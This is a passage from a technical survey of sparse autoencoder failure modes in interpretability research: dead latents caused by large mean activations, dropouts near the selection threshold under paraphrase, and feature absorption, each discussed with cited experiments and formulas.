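The TopK column includes the latents that ReLU alone would kill. At $\gamma = 5$, about 20 in every 100 latents never have a positive score, and another 74 have a positive score at least once but never reach the top 64. The TopK formula is an approximation for large $\gamma$, and it matched Simon and colleagues' synthetic results closely only when $\gamma$ was above about 3. At $\gamma = 1$, the signals also spread the scores out and raise the cutoff. The formula leaves out this effect, so its estimate of 3.3% is probably too low.

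To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues counted the dead latents in untrained SAEs for 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These correlations measure only how well $\gamma$ orders the layers, but the predicted rates were often close to the measured ones too. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 each have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead in both before training.

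The ReLU formula tends to overestimate the number of dead latents when the activations have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the signal typically peaked at 8 standard deviations instead of about 4.3, which was high enough to activate many latents that the formula counts as dead.

### Latents that fire on everything

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, on average as many latents have a constant part so high that they always fire as have one so low that they never fire. In an untrained ReLU SAE at $\gamma = 15$, about 39% of the latents never fire, another 39% fire on every input, and the remaining 22% fire on some inputs but not others. With a very large $\gamma$, TopK selects the same $k$ latents on almost every input.

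An always-on latent has perfect recall for any concept, and its precision equals the concept's base rate. If chess comes up in 1% of texts, a latent that fires on every text detects chess with 1% precision. In a TopK SAE, it also takes up an active slot that a more specific latent could have used. In early experiments with SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, MacMillan and Ouellette found that a small set of latents fired on every example and most of the dictionary went unused, which was one reason they switched to TopK.

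Whether a latent counts as "dead" or "always on" depends on the sample. A latent that fires on all English text looks useless on an English corpus but could be an excellent detector of English on a mixed one. The latents in Simon and colleagues' account are useless because their firing comes from the average activation and is unrelated to any property that some inputs have and others lack.

### Two routes to revival

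If the problem is a constant offset, the SAE could in principle correct it during training. An SAE with $b_{\text{dec}} = \mu$ subtracts the average activation before encoding, which removes the constant part of every score. Simon and colleagues tracked this correction on synthetic activations with $\gamma = 20$ and found that latents recover by two routes, one much faster than the other.

Latents that had ranked too low to make the TopK cutoff started firing again within about 200,000 training steps. At first, the latents that point along $\mu$ fire on every input and grow stronger until together they reconstruct the average. Their scores then fall, which lowers the cutoff and lets other latents into the top $k$. This recovery happened even with $b_{\text{dec}}$ frozen.

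Latents with permanently negative scores recovered far more slowly. They need $b_{\text{dec}}$ to move towards $\mu$, and none recovered when $b_{\text{dec}}$ was frozen. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, $b_{\text{dec}}$ covered 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within about 200,000 steps. When $\gamma$ was 20, it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps, or roughly 8 billion training examples. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after the same number of steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

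$b_{\text{dec}}$ approaches $\mu$ slowly for two reasons. First, a small change in an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of the activation, whereas a change in $b_{\text{dec}}$ has the same effect regardless of that size, so the encoder adapts to a large average much sooner. Second, once the firing latents reconstruct $\mu$, little error is left to move $b_{\text{dec}}$ toward it. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except $b_{\text{dec}}$, it reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps. When the latents trained alongside it, it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

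The fast route also kills some latents. As scores fall, places open in the top $k$, but some working latents drop below zero, where only the slow route can revive them. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancelled half of the revivals, and at 30 or more they cancelled nearly all. The total number of dead latents then looks flat, even though many individual latents are changing status.

Recovery time depends on the absolute size of $\mu$, which $\gamma$ does not measure. In the AlphaFold3 and ESM3 layers that started with 98% dead latents, $\mu$ has length 80,000 and 500 respectively. After the same amount of training, the AlphaFold3 layer still had 98% dead latents, while the ESM3 layer had 83%.

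### Starting from the average

The obvious remedy is mean-centering, which sets $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the average activation before training starts. Without any auxiliary loss, it reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, an uncentered SAE ended training with about 75% of its latents dead, while a centered one stayed close to zero throughout. Centering made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low.

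The additional latents also help detect known biological concepts. Simon and colleagues counted a concept as covered if at least one latent detected it with an F1 above 0.7. Of 187 concepts tested on ESM3, an uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents covered 73, a centered one of the same size covered 127, and a centered SAE with only 2,048 latents covered 100. Reducing the number of dead latents does not always improve coverage. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length before training, another common step, cut the dead share on ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE covered fewer concepts than one trained without rescaling.

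Mean-centering predates Simon and colleagues' work. Anthropic used it in 2023 and dropped it from some later work, and Gao and colleagues also used it. Simon and colleagues explain when it matters, and their explanation also accounts for two exceptions.

The first is Evo1, a genomic model, where centering only lowered the share of latents dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal directions of its activations carry 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with these directions have the largest signals and rank highest on every input. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance (PCA whitening) left no latents dead at initialization. It also changes the training objective, because errors in low-variance directions now count as much as errors in any other.

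The other exception concerns how to compute the average. A few tokens with extreme activations can pull the mean far from the typical activation. In a layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, and 88.3% were dead after centering on the mean. Centering on the geometric median, which such outliers barely affect, left no latents dead at initialization.

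This result suggests a risk under distribution shift, because $\mu$ depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the average moves to $\mu'$ on new text, the constant part of every score changes by $w_i \cdot (\mu' - \mu)$. A latent that was dead throughout training could then start to fire, perhaps on every input from the new source. Its encoder direction would still be roughly its random initial one, so its firing would not represent any concept. Simon and colleagues did not test this, because they counted dead latents on held-out examples from the same dataset.

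### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Older remedies give a dead latent a new direction or an artificial gradient. Resampling periodically resets the weights of dead latents during training so that they point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when they trained ReLU SAEs for comparison, and these SAEs had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

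Ghost gradients, a method from Anthropic, calculate what dead latents would reconstruct if they were active and train them on the result. The gradient's size depends on the exponential of the latent's score. Simon and colleagues found that the method did not repair deaths caused by a large average, and they suspect the gradient becomes tiny when the score is far below zero.

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, asks the dead latents to reconstruct what the living ones missed. On each input it takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, selects the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them), and computes their joint reconstruction $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

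$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This adds about 10% to the computing cost. Gao and colleagues combined it with a second measure, starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, ended up dead. The figure reflects the two measures together with mean-centering, so AuxK cannot claim all the credit.

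Elsewhere AuxK has been less successful. In the middle layer of ESM3, it lowered the dead share from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. In the worst models, Simon and colleagues could not get the dead share below 75%. They attribute this to AuxK applying ReLU before computing $\hat{e}$, so a latent with a negative score contributes nothing and gets no gradient from this loss either. AuxK mainly stops working latents from falling below zero when the cutoff drops. This makes a large difference when $\gamma$ is 10 to 20, but at 30 or more, most of the latents with permanently negative scores started that way.

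AuxK can also be less effective when few latents may fire. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast with 16 to 256 active latents per input and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. The sparsest SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in large dictionaries, and some never got 90% of them firing. In the synthetic benchmark, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs still had dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite AuxK. A Matryoshka SAE's first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, but AuxK trained the dead ones among them on the much smaller error left by the whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested group an auxiliary loss based on its own error, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

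None of these methods prevents latents that fire at the start from dying during training. With a strong sparsity penalty, a mean-centered ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 went from no dead latents to about 80%. Very high learning rates had a similar effect on synthetic data. Adam, the usual optimizer, can make the problem worse because it bases each update partly on a running average of past gradients. When a latent fires again after a long silence, that outdated average can produce an update so large that the latent immediately stops firing. Simon and colleagues cite work in which such deaths fell substantially with a variant of Adam that updates the average only for latents with a gradient.

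A low dead count is a poor guide to the quality of the remaining latents. In the synthetic benchmark, matching pursuit SAEs had no dead latents at any setting but had the lowest F1 of all the designs. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest peak F1, despite having many dead latents at low L0. Simon and colleagues eliminated dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 by centering, but more than 640 latents then fired on each input, ten times the target.

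AuxK may also harm latents for rare concepts. Gao and colleagues note that a latent firing about once in 10 million tokens counts as dead during training, so AuxK starts retraining it on whatever the other latents fail to reconstruct. A latent for a rare disease could lose its direction this way while the SAE trains on general web text, and then be missing when someone applies the SAE to medical notes, where the disease is common.

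## Latents that drop out near the selection threshold

A latent that is far from dead can fire on one sentence and stay silent on a paraphrase of it, even when nothing is wrong with its weights. If its score is close to the cutoff, a slight change in the input is enough to push it below.

### How a small change silences a latent

When rewording a sentence changes the activation vector by $\delta$, the score of latent $i$ changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$, as with any other shift in the input. In a JumpReLU SAE with threshold $\theta_i$, the latent's active margin is $m_i = a_i - \theta_i$, and it goes silent when its score falls by at least that much:

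$$w_i \cdot \delta \le -m_i$$

Only the component of $\delta$ along the encoder direction $w_i$ changes the latent's score. A small change directly against $w_i$ can silence the latent, even though a large change at right angles to $w_i$ would not affect its score.

Under TopK, the cutoff moves too. A firing latent keeps its place as long as it outscores the best latent outside the top $k$. If that rival is latent $j$, the active margin is $a_i - a_j$, and the rival overtakes when

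$$(w_j - w_i) \cdot \delta > a_i - a_j$$

TopK SAEs usually also set negative pre-activations to zero, so a latent fires only if its pre-activation is both positive and among the $k$ largest.

Take three latents and an active budget of $k = 2$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the original | 3.0 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Score on the paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

On the original text, latents 1 and 2 fire, and latent 2 has a margin of 0.02. On the paraphrase, latent 2's score is only 3% lower, but latent 3 now scores higher and fires instead. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.9 for every latent would have kept latent 2, whose margin would have shrunk from 0.12 to 0.09. Latent 3 would have fired on both texts. Other latents' scores don't affect whether a latent passes a fixed threshold, but a latent can still drop out when its own score falls, as latent 2 would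 have with a threshold of 1.00.

The SAE's output changes far more than its input. Latent 2's value drops from 1.02 to zero and latent 3's rises from zero to 1.01. If the encoder and decoder directions are each perpendicular and of length one, a $\delta$ of length 0.03 is enough to produce these scores, and the reconstruction moves by about 1.44.

### How often the selection changes

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how easily the selection changes in public TopK SAEs for two small Pythia models. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 or 32 can fire on a token. Li removed one firing latent's contribution from the activation at one layer, ran the model on to the next layer, and checked whether the SAE there still selected the same latents. The selection changed in 74–89% of cases, and in 19–25% when Li reduced the latent's value by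 only a tenth.

Latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in latent values. The value of such a latent typically changed six to ten times as much as its score. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a latent pushed some other latent across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings made up only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU latent's value shrinks towards zero with its score, so the latent is barely firing just before it goes silent, whereas a TopK or JumpReLU latent can drop to zero from a substantial value.

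### Paraphrases and the active budget

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded the text, whereas Li's tests intervene directly on a model's activations. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 short texts, and the researchers checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They then measured how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. They call this rate sensitivity, though they measured it on paraphrases rather than on new texts like those Tian and colleagues used.

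The main experiments use TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Sensitivity fell mostly in latents that Huang and colleagues call rare, which fire on 0.5–5% of activations. When they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and $k$ from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Sensitivity stayed above 0.95 for latents that fire on at least half of all activations.

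To find out whether the width or the active budget was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, three times each. Width hardly mattered. Averaged over the values of $k$, rare-latent sensitivity was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. The active budget made a large difference:

| Active budget $k$ | Rare-latent sensitivity | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
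|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A near tie means that the scores of the last latent inside the top $k$ and the first one outside it differ by less than 0.01. In the widest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have favoured the setting that was worst for rare latents.

A larger budget doesn't necessarily make any given latent less reliable. Raising $k$ in a finished SAE lowers the cutoff, so every latent already selected clears it by a wider margin. In the example with three latents, $k = 3$ would have kept latent 2 on both texts. The average probably falls because the extra places go to latents with weak scores, which then count as firing but are easily lost. This would also explain why Tian and colleagues, whose test texts imitated mostly strong firings, found the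 opposite trend, with higher sensitivity in SAEs that have more active latents. Huang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each budget, so their design can't separate the effect of adding weaker latents from the effect of changes in the latents themselves.

The rare group also leaves out most of the dictionary. In the widest SAE, 2,599 of the 11,892 live latents were rare in this sense, and about 8,800 fired even less often, too seldom for a stable estimate. The SAEs were also trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for most of the public ones that Li tested. At the largest width and budget, rare-latent sensitivity fell from 0.793 after 200,000 tokens to 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after 10 million. Nobody has shown where it would settle with a full training run.

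### How well the margin predicts a dropout

If near ties cause dropouts, latents with the thinnest margins should be lost most often. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents by their margin on the original text and looked at what happened on the paraphrase:

| Margin on the original | Share lost | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
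| 0.16–0.34 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.34–0.56 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.88–1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31–2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.10–4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the rates near the cutoff are probably too high. The table covers about 37,760 cases, all 128 places in the selection for each of 295 pairs of texts. With a budget this large, some places go to latents with scores below zero, which never fired.

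The ranks also indicate that competition cannot explain all the losses among latents with margins between 0.56 and 0.88. Of these latents, 68% count as lost, yet the group's average rank on the paraphrase was 99, well inside the top 128. If all the lost latents had fallen out of the top 128, the rest would have needed an average rank of 37 or better, having started at around 72. More likely, many of the lost latents stayed in the top 128 but had scores of zero or less.

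A second measure, AUROC, suggests a weaker link. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lost latent had a thinner margin than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The table alone implies an AUROC of about 0.90, but Huang and colleagues report 0.728 for this layer, presumably because they exclude latents that had not fired on the original. At six other layers of GPT-2, AUROC ranged from 0.747 to 0.850. The margin is a useful but far from complete predictor at all seven layers.

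Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where each latent has a fixed threshold and its selection doesn't depend on how strongly other latents activate. The share of latents lost fell from 62% among those closest to their thresholds to 1.5% among those farthest away, and was about 24% overall.

The 62% is informative in itself. Let $\eta_i$ be the change in a latent's margin from the original to the paraphrase. The chance of losing the latent is

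$$P(\text{lost}) = P(\eta_i < -m_i)$$

If paraphrasing raised and lowered margins equally often, the fraction of latents that drop out could never exceed one half. But in the group closest to the thresholds, the average margin fell from 0.10 to −0.34. Part of this fall is probably a selection effect, because the test includes only latents that fired on the original text, and some of them fired because its wording happened to raise their scores. Selecting latents that fired on the paraphrase and testing them on the original would produce losses in the same way.

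### Averaged activations

The SAEs in the GPT-2 experiments learn to reconstruct the activations of single tokens, but for the paraphrase test, Huang and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens in a text and feed the SAE that one vector. This avoids having to match the tokens of a paraphrase to those of the original, which don't line up because the words and their order differ. But averaging also changes what the test measures, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use.

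Scores are linear in the activation vector up to a constant, so a latent's score on the average of $T$ token vectors is the average of its scores:

$$a_i(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(x_t)$$

Suppose a latent scores 12 on one token of a 40-token text and −0.5 on each of the others. It would fire strongly in normal use of the SAE, but its average score is about −0.19, so it doesn't fire in this test. A latent that scores 0.3 on every token could fire in the test even if it is never selected on any single token. Averaging the vectors therefore adds a distribution shift to the one caused by the paraphrase.

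Averaging token activations appears to change how often latents fire. As a control, Huang and colleagues checked whether rare latents that fired on one text also fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text, and found that they did 45% of the time. These latents fire on at most 5% of token activations, so the rate should be at most 5% if averaged vectors behave like token activations. Averaging probably removes much of what distinguishes one text from another, so the same latents fire on many texts. It may also bring scores closer together and create some of the near ties. Li's experiments use single token positions, so they confirm that selections are fragile even without averaging, but they don't measure how many latents an ordinary paraphrase would silence.

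### Pairwise rank stabilization

Huang and colleagues propose a repair that adds a second loss to the SAE's training, called pairwise rank stabilization. It works on pairs of averaged vectors, $x$ for a text and $x'$ for its paraphrase:

1. List the latents that fire on $x$. Call this set $S(x)$.
2. On $x'$, find the $R$ latents ranked just below the cutoff, from place $k + 1$ to place $k + R$, and combine their scores into a reference level $B$.
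3. Penalize every latent in $S(x)$ whose score on $x'$ is not at least $\gamma$ above $B$.

The formulas are

$$B = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=k+1}^{k+R} e^{a_{(j)}(x')/\tau}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in S(x)} \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B)\bigr)$$

where $a_{(j)}(x')$ is the $j$-th highest score on the paraphrase. The level $B$ lies between the average and the highest of the $R$ scores, and $\tau$ sets how close it comes to the highest. The main version uses $R = 8$, $\tau = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.004. If $B$ is 1.00, a latent that fired on the original and scores 0.80 on the paraphrase incurs a penalty of 0.21 before weighting, and one that scores 1.05 incurs none.

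On the 148 pairs that Huang and colleagues used to compare methods, the results for the widest SAE were as follows:

| Added training objective | Rare-latent sensitivity | Near ties | Reconstruction error | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Agreement between the two active sets | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| A wider gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
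| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the number of near ties but made rare latents less reliable and quadrupled the reconstruction error. Rank stabilization did not change how common near ties were, but it changed which latents were selected in them. The number of near ties alone is therefore a poor measure of how reliable an SAE's latents are.

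The researchers then kept the settings fixed and tested the SAEs on 1,712 pairs from 856 new texts. Rare-latent sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. The gain on the first collection was 12.3 points, but this probably overstates the method's benefit because it comes from the best of sixteen settings. All sixteen improved on the baseline by at least 4.9 points. Even after the repair, 44% of rare-latent firings on the new texts disappeared when the text was paraphrased.

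Results on other models were weaker. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points from an already high 0.929 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and fell by 0.8 points from 0.647 on Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method had less to correct on Gemma, where only about 18% of the texts had a near tie. But Qwen had the highest share of the three models, at 74%, and still gained little, so this share does not predict the benefit well.

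The loss may also make rare latents fire too readily. It rewards a latent for firing on both members of a pair but never penalizes it for firing on a text with another meaning. The repair raised the share of rare latents that fired from 69.0% to 75.5% on true paraphrases, and from 45.2% to 50.7% in the control with unrelated paraphrases. The gap between the two shares, which shows how well the latents distinguish a text's own paraphrase from an unrelated one, grew by only one point. Huang and colleagues also mention an audit in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

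### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues compared activations at the same word instead of averaging over a whole text. For their yellow-shovel test, they took 200 nouns and added up to five compatible adjectives to each, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel". The models process text from left to right, so the activation at the noun can reflect the adjectives before it. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, with a JumpReLU SAE of about 16,000 latents.

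Between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun went silent when adjectives came before it. The share was higher in later layers and grew by roughly 20 percentage points between the first adjective and the fifth. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Since this is a JumpReLU SAE, the lost latents' own scores must have fallen below their thresholds.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents fired at some earlier point, usually at the noun. The share was lower in the first and last layers. These figures are somewhat uncertain because an SAE trained on one layer may fire wrongly on activations from another.

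Bolik and colleagues then examined the lost latents that had fired earlier, using each latent's score at the noun in the layer where the loss occurred. About 80% had scores near zero, meaning between $-\theta_i$ and $\theta_i$, and few had strongly negative scores. They conclude that the latents' directions had mostly disappeared from the activation and that nothing was actively pushing against them. The result doesn't show that these latents had thin margins, because the near-zero group would include both a latent whose score fell from ten times its threshold to zero and one whose score ended just below its threshold.

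Other models gave different results, perhaps because of their sparsity rules. For Mistral-7B, almost all the lost latents that had fired earlier had negative scores. Its SAEs use ReLU, under which a silent latent cannot have a positive score, and the researchers counted a negative score as near zero only if it was no lower than −0.1. For GPT-2, few of the lost latents had near-zero or negative scores. Its SAEs use TopK, so many of these latents probably still had clearly positive scores but were silent because other latents scored higher.

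Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses. The first is interference from the directions that the adjective adds. Adding random latent directions to the noun's activation silenced a similar share of latents in some layers. But these losses did not grow with depth, whereas losses from real adjectives do, and the added vector was as long as the activation itself, which is a severe disturbance. The second explanation is absorption by more specific latents. This is probably not the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost about as many latents as other SAEs.

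### When silence is correct

These studies count every dropout as a loss, but some latents may correctly go silent, because a latent can encode wording that the edit removes. One of Huang and colleagues' paraphrases changes "favorite color" to "most cherished color", and a latent for the word "favorite" should go silent there. They acknowledge the problem and leave open how many of the lost latents represent a concept that is still present. In Bolik and colleagues' sentences, adding the first adjective changes the word before the noun from "a" to a descriptive word. A latent for nouns that directly follow an article would then go silent, and later adjectives would have no further effect on it. This might be one reason the first adjective silences the most latents.

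The model's own representation may also have changed. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the same stretch of text before and after changes around it, using 27 SAEs for eight language models. In every SAE, irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper changed latent values more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. Latents chosen because they repeatedly moved in one direction on some versions of a prompt moved the same way on 95% of new versions, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents. Near ties at the selection threshold are unlikely to produce such consistent movement by chance. It could reflect a real change in how the model represents the text, but that wouldn't show that the latent's concept had gone.

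Li's results show that some of the turnover among selected latents comes from the selection rule and doesn't correspond to any change in the model. When latents entered and left the selection, the reconstruction typically changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation did. The SAE's reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess.

Comparing scores before and after the change would separate some of the cases with little extra computation. If a latent's score barely moved and another latent's score rose above it, as in the example with three latents, its silence is no evidence that the concept has gone. If its score fell from far above the cutoff to near zero, the activation did change, and the next step is to find out how. Two edits to the text would help identify latents that encode wording. One replaces the key word but keeps the meaning,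 and the other keeps the word but uses it in a sentence about something else. A latent that goes silent after the first edit and still fires after the second needs a different label, and its silence on the paraphrase was correct.

For the remaining latents, a linear probe trained on many phrasings of the concept can test whether the activation still encodes it. To test whether the model also uses the concept, researchers can remove the concept's direction from the activation on the paraphrase and check whether the model's output changes as it does on the original. If the output changes in the same way, the model is still using the concept and the latent should have fired.

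Inserting predicted latent values into the model can give misleading test results if the old reconstruction error is kept. Li did this in an experiment on subject–verb agreement. Predictions that correctly included the entering and leaving latents had an average error of 0.285 for the change in the model's output, compared with 0.146 for predictions that ignored them and 0.237 for assuming no change. The correct predictions did worst because the test left out the change in reconstruction error that normally offsets the effect of latents entering and leaving. Editing the original activation directly avoids this problem.

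A latent can also wrongly drop out without causing any harm. If a linear classifier takes the latents as input, losing one changes the classifier's score by exactly that latent's weight times its former value. Mei and Ma found that the size of the changes in latent values was only weakly related to how much they reduced a safety classifier's margin for a correct decision. The reduction also depended on the direction of each change and the classifier's weight on that latent.

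None of these studies separates correct dropouts from mistaken ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, the repaired SAEs still lose 44% of rare firings, so the share lost by mistake is at most 44% and could be much lower.

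## General latents silenced by more specific ones

A general latent can also go silent because a more specific latent fires in its place. For example, a latent that fires on words beginning with S may stay silent on "short", where a latent for that word fires and writes the "starts with S" direction along with its own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect absorption. The general latent misses these cases on the training text too, so absorption doesn't require a paraphrase or any other change in the input.

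### The word "short"

Spelling is a convenient test because a word's first letter is unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. For each probe, they then looked for the latent with the closest encoder direction in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

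No SAE matched the probes at detecting a word's first letter. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs where few latents fire per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs where many do. In one layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, the SAE activates latent 1085, which is specific to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants.

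The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they first removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

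The paraphrase experiments couldn't show whether a dropout was mistaken or correct, but here there is good evidence of a mistake. The activation encodes the S and the model uses it to answer, so latent 6510 should have fired.

Absorption may also explain why edits to a single latent work unevenly. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The edit changed the answer completely for some words but had no effect for others. On "short", zeroing latent 6510 does nothing because that latent is already at zero.

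### Why training rewards the gap

Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general concept (the parent) and $f_2$ the direction of a specific one (the child). Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and the child never occurs without the parent. When both are present, $x = f_1 + f_2$. An SAE can reconstruct this input exactly in two ways:

| | Decoder directions in use | Latent values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
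| Separate latents | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One merged latent | $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the merged latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. This only works if the parent's latent stays silent when the child is present, which an encoder direction of $w_1 = f_1 - f_2$ achieves. The latent's score is then 1 when the parent occurs alone and $1 - 1 = 0$ when the child occurs with it.

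Chanin and colleagues prove that partial steps in this direction pay off too. They give the parent's latent the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's latent the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$, with $\delta$ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction stays exact throughout, while the total activation falls from 2 to 1. Their total ends at 1 rather than 1.41 because they let the merged decoder direction grow longer than one. With its length fixed at one, as is usual in SAEs with this penalty, the total is

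$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. Training can therefore drift into absorption gradually, lowering the loss at every step.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a merged latent uses one of the k active slots instead of two, so the other slot can go to a latent that reduces the error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument with a toy model of four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The parent occurred in 25% of inputs and each of the other features in 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the child could only occur with the parent, the parent's latent kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder learned to activate it only when the parent occurred without the child. The latent therefore missed one in five of the parent's instances (80% recall). The two unrelated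 features were unaffected. A BatchTopK SAE on a slightly larger toy model showed the same pattern.

Real concepts vary in strength, and then absorption is often only partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent, the latents took these values:

| Parent in the input | Child in the input | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
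| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent supplies a nearly fixed amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, and the parent's latent fires only to make up any shortfall. An activation of 0.12 still counts as firing here, but a JumpReLU threshold or competition under TopK could easily silence it. Chanin and colleagues found a milder form of this effect when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

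### When the mix of cases changes

Absorption makes a latent's recall depend on the mix of cases, as with the chess latent on the site for players. If $q_c$ is the share of a concept's instances that belong to case $c$, and $r_c$ is the latent's recall on that case, its overall recall is

$$\text{recall} = \sum_c q_c r_c$$

A hypothetical example is a latent for medicines that fires on every medicine except warfarin, a blood thinner, because a separate warfarin latent has absorbed that case.

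| | Training text | Notes from a blood-clotting clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of medicine mentions that are warfarin | 5% | 40% |
| Recall on warfarin | 0% | 0% |
| Recall on other medicines | 100% | 100% |
| Overall recall | 95% | 60% |

Recall falls by 35 percentage points even though no weights change. The reconstruction does not necessarily get worse, because the warfarin latent still adds the medicine direction to it.

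A general latent could also have higher recall on unfamiliar cases than on the training text. An SAE tends to learn specific latents for cases that are common in its training text. A medicine that came onto the market after that text was collected has no latent of its own, so the general medicine latent may well fire on it, provided the model recognizes the new name as a medicine.

### Measuring absorption

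Some specific latents are a sign of feature splitting rather than absorption. In feature splitting, several latents divide a concept between them in a way a reader can recognize. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that one SAE had a latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". To allow for splitting, they start with the single best latent for a letter and add more as long as each one raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03. The selected latents are the letter's main latents.

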